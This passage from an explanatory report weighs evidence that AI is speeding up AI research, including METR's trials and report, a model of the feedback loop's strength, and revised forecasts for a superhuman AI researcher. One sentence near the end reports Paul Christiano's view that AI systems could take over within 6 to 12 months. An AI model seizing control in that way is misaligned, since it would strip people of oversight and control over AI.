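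Controlled trials would be more convincing than staff surveys or counts of lines of code. The best-known trial, METR (2025), is now mainly of historical interest. It gave experienced programmers real tasks and decided at random when they could use AI. They took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor today, a reported 12-fold uplift would really be about 8-fold. This correction is only a guess, because the trial tested the tools of early 2025 on programmers with little experience of them.

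In METR's follow-up to the trial, programmers avoided submitting tasks that they might have to do without AI (METR, 2026). One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Avoiding these tasks leaves those where AI helps least, so such a trial underestimates AI's benefit. As AI becomes more useful, it also becomes harder to find people willing to work without it.

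Counting discoveries avoids the need for a control group. In an August 2026 METR note, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush searched public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had sped up discovery. Anyone can check public records, but they omit the algorithms that AI companies keep secret, where an acceleration inside a company would show up first.

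AI researchers have mostly pointed to computing power as the limit. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked them to imagine having abundant AI labour and estimate how much sooner ten years of progress would arrive. Most said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. Field, Douglas and Krueger conducted their interviews just before the period in which METR found the acceleration.

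METR found no obvious bottleneck, but those researchers could still be right, because a shortage of chips matters much more with a thousand times as much labour than with ten times as much. A company could double its pace by removing delays in writing and fixing code, and then have to wait for chips.

### A loop that levels off and one that does not

A doubling in speed sounds as if the loop must already sustain itself. In the September model, it need not. Let s be the strength of the loop, with the threshold at one. If chips, staff and other outside inputs keep growing as they did before, the pace of progress eventually settles at:

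pace with the loop / pace without it = 1 / (1 − s)

A loop strength of 0.5 would permanently double the pace of progress, and the calibration's 0.56 would multiply it by 2.3. Ramez Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2 would make progress only 11 to 25 percent faster. METR's main result counts against a loop that weak, although the lowest of its alternative estimates is consistent with one.

The pace takes time to settle, however, so a single year of data is hard to interpret. The next table shows how the pace would change if a loop of fixed strength suddenly started in an industry where algorithms and training compute had each been tripling every year. The calculation again sets the return to research at one and ignores duplicated work. All figures are multiples of the old pace.

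| Strength of the loop | Average over the first year | At the end of the first year | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 5 | Keeps rising |

METR's figure of 1.9 fits with a loop of strength 0.5 that has been building up for two years and is nearly at its final pace. It fits equally well with a loop of strength 0.9 that started in October 2025 and is on its way to a tenfold acceleration. The upper half of METR's interval is compatible with a loop above the threshold. The real loop has not kept a fixed strength, since each new model has changed how much AI can do.

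A shortage of chips or of easy improvements could still weaken the acceleration, and progress would then level off after a spurt. The doubling in 2026 would look the same whether it was such a spurt or the start of a much larger acceleration. The doubling does show that the speed of human engineers was limiting progress, and that AI has partly removed that limit without another immediately taking its place.

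Another year of measurements would distinguish these cases fairly well, because a loop that has settled would stay near double speed, while a loop of 0.9 would average several times the old pace. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model will complicate the comparison.

### Forecasts before and after the report

Before METR's report, most forecasters thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely to come soon. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave 8 percent. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published a simple model in which 99 percent of AI research is automated by around 2032. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, was more confident, and in May 2026 gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an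 AI system could build its own successor without help.

The strongest reaction came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the well-known scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI that a company would rather have than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

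| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of a detailed model that match the 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI | February 2027 |

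The dates agree quite closely, but the methods are not independent. Most use data from a single company, two use the staff's own reports of uplift, and all assume that a recent trend will continue until AI replaces the best researchers. If agents do the easier part of research first, the last part will take longer than the trend suggests.

Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match or exceed the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026 he would have said it was most of a decade away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, who once argued for a gradual takeoff, now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants companies to pause.

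On the other side, Naam made his case for a weak loop in September, before METR's report. METR's figures count against his estimate, but much less against Toby Ord's doubts about an intelligence explosion, since progress can double in speed without growing towards infinity. Salvaggio questions the term "self-improvement" and asks what the "self" is. METR describes improvement in a company of people and machines, where the people still make the most important contributions.

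Forecasters on both sides have a poor record on this question. Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula several of these calculations use, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Less than three months before METR's report, Lifland and colleagues gave an acceleration as large as the one they now infer under a 4 percent chance, even in their most aggressive forecast. They have several possible explanations for the error but have not been able to settle on one, which is a good reason to doubt that their revised model can predict the date of the next step to within a few months.
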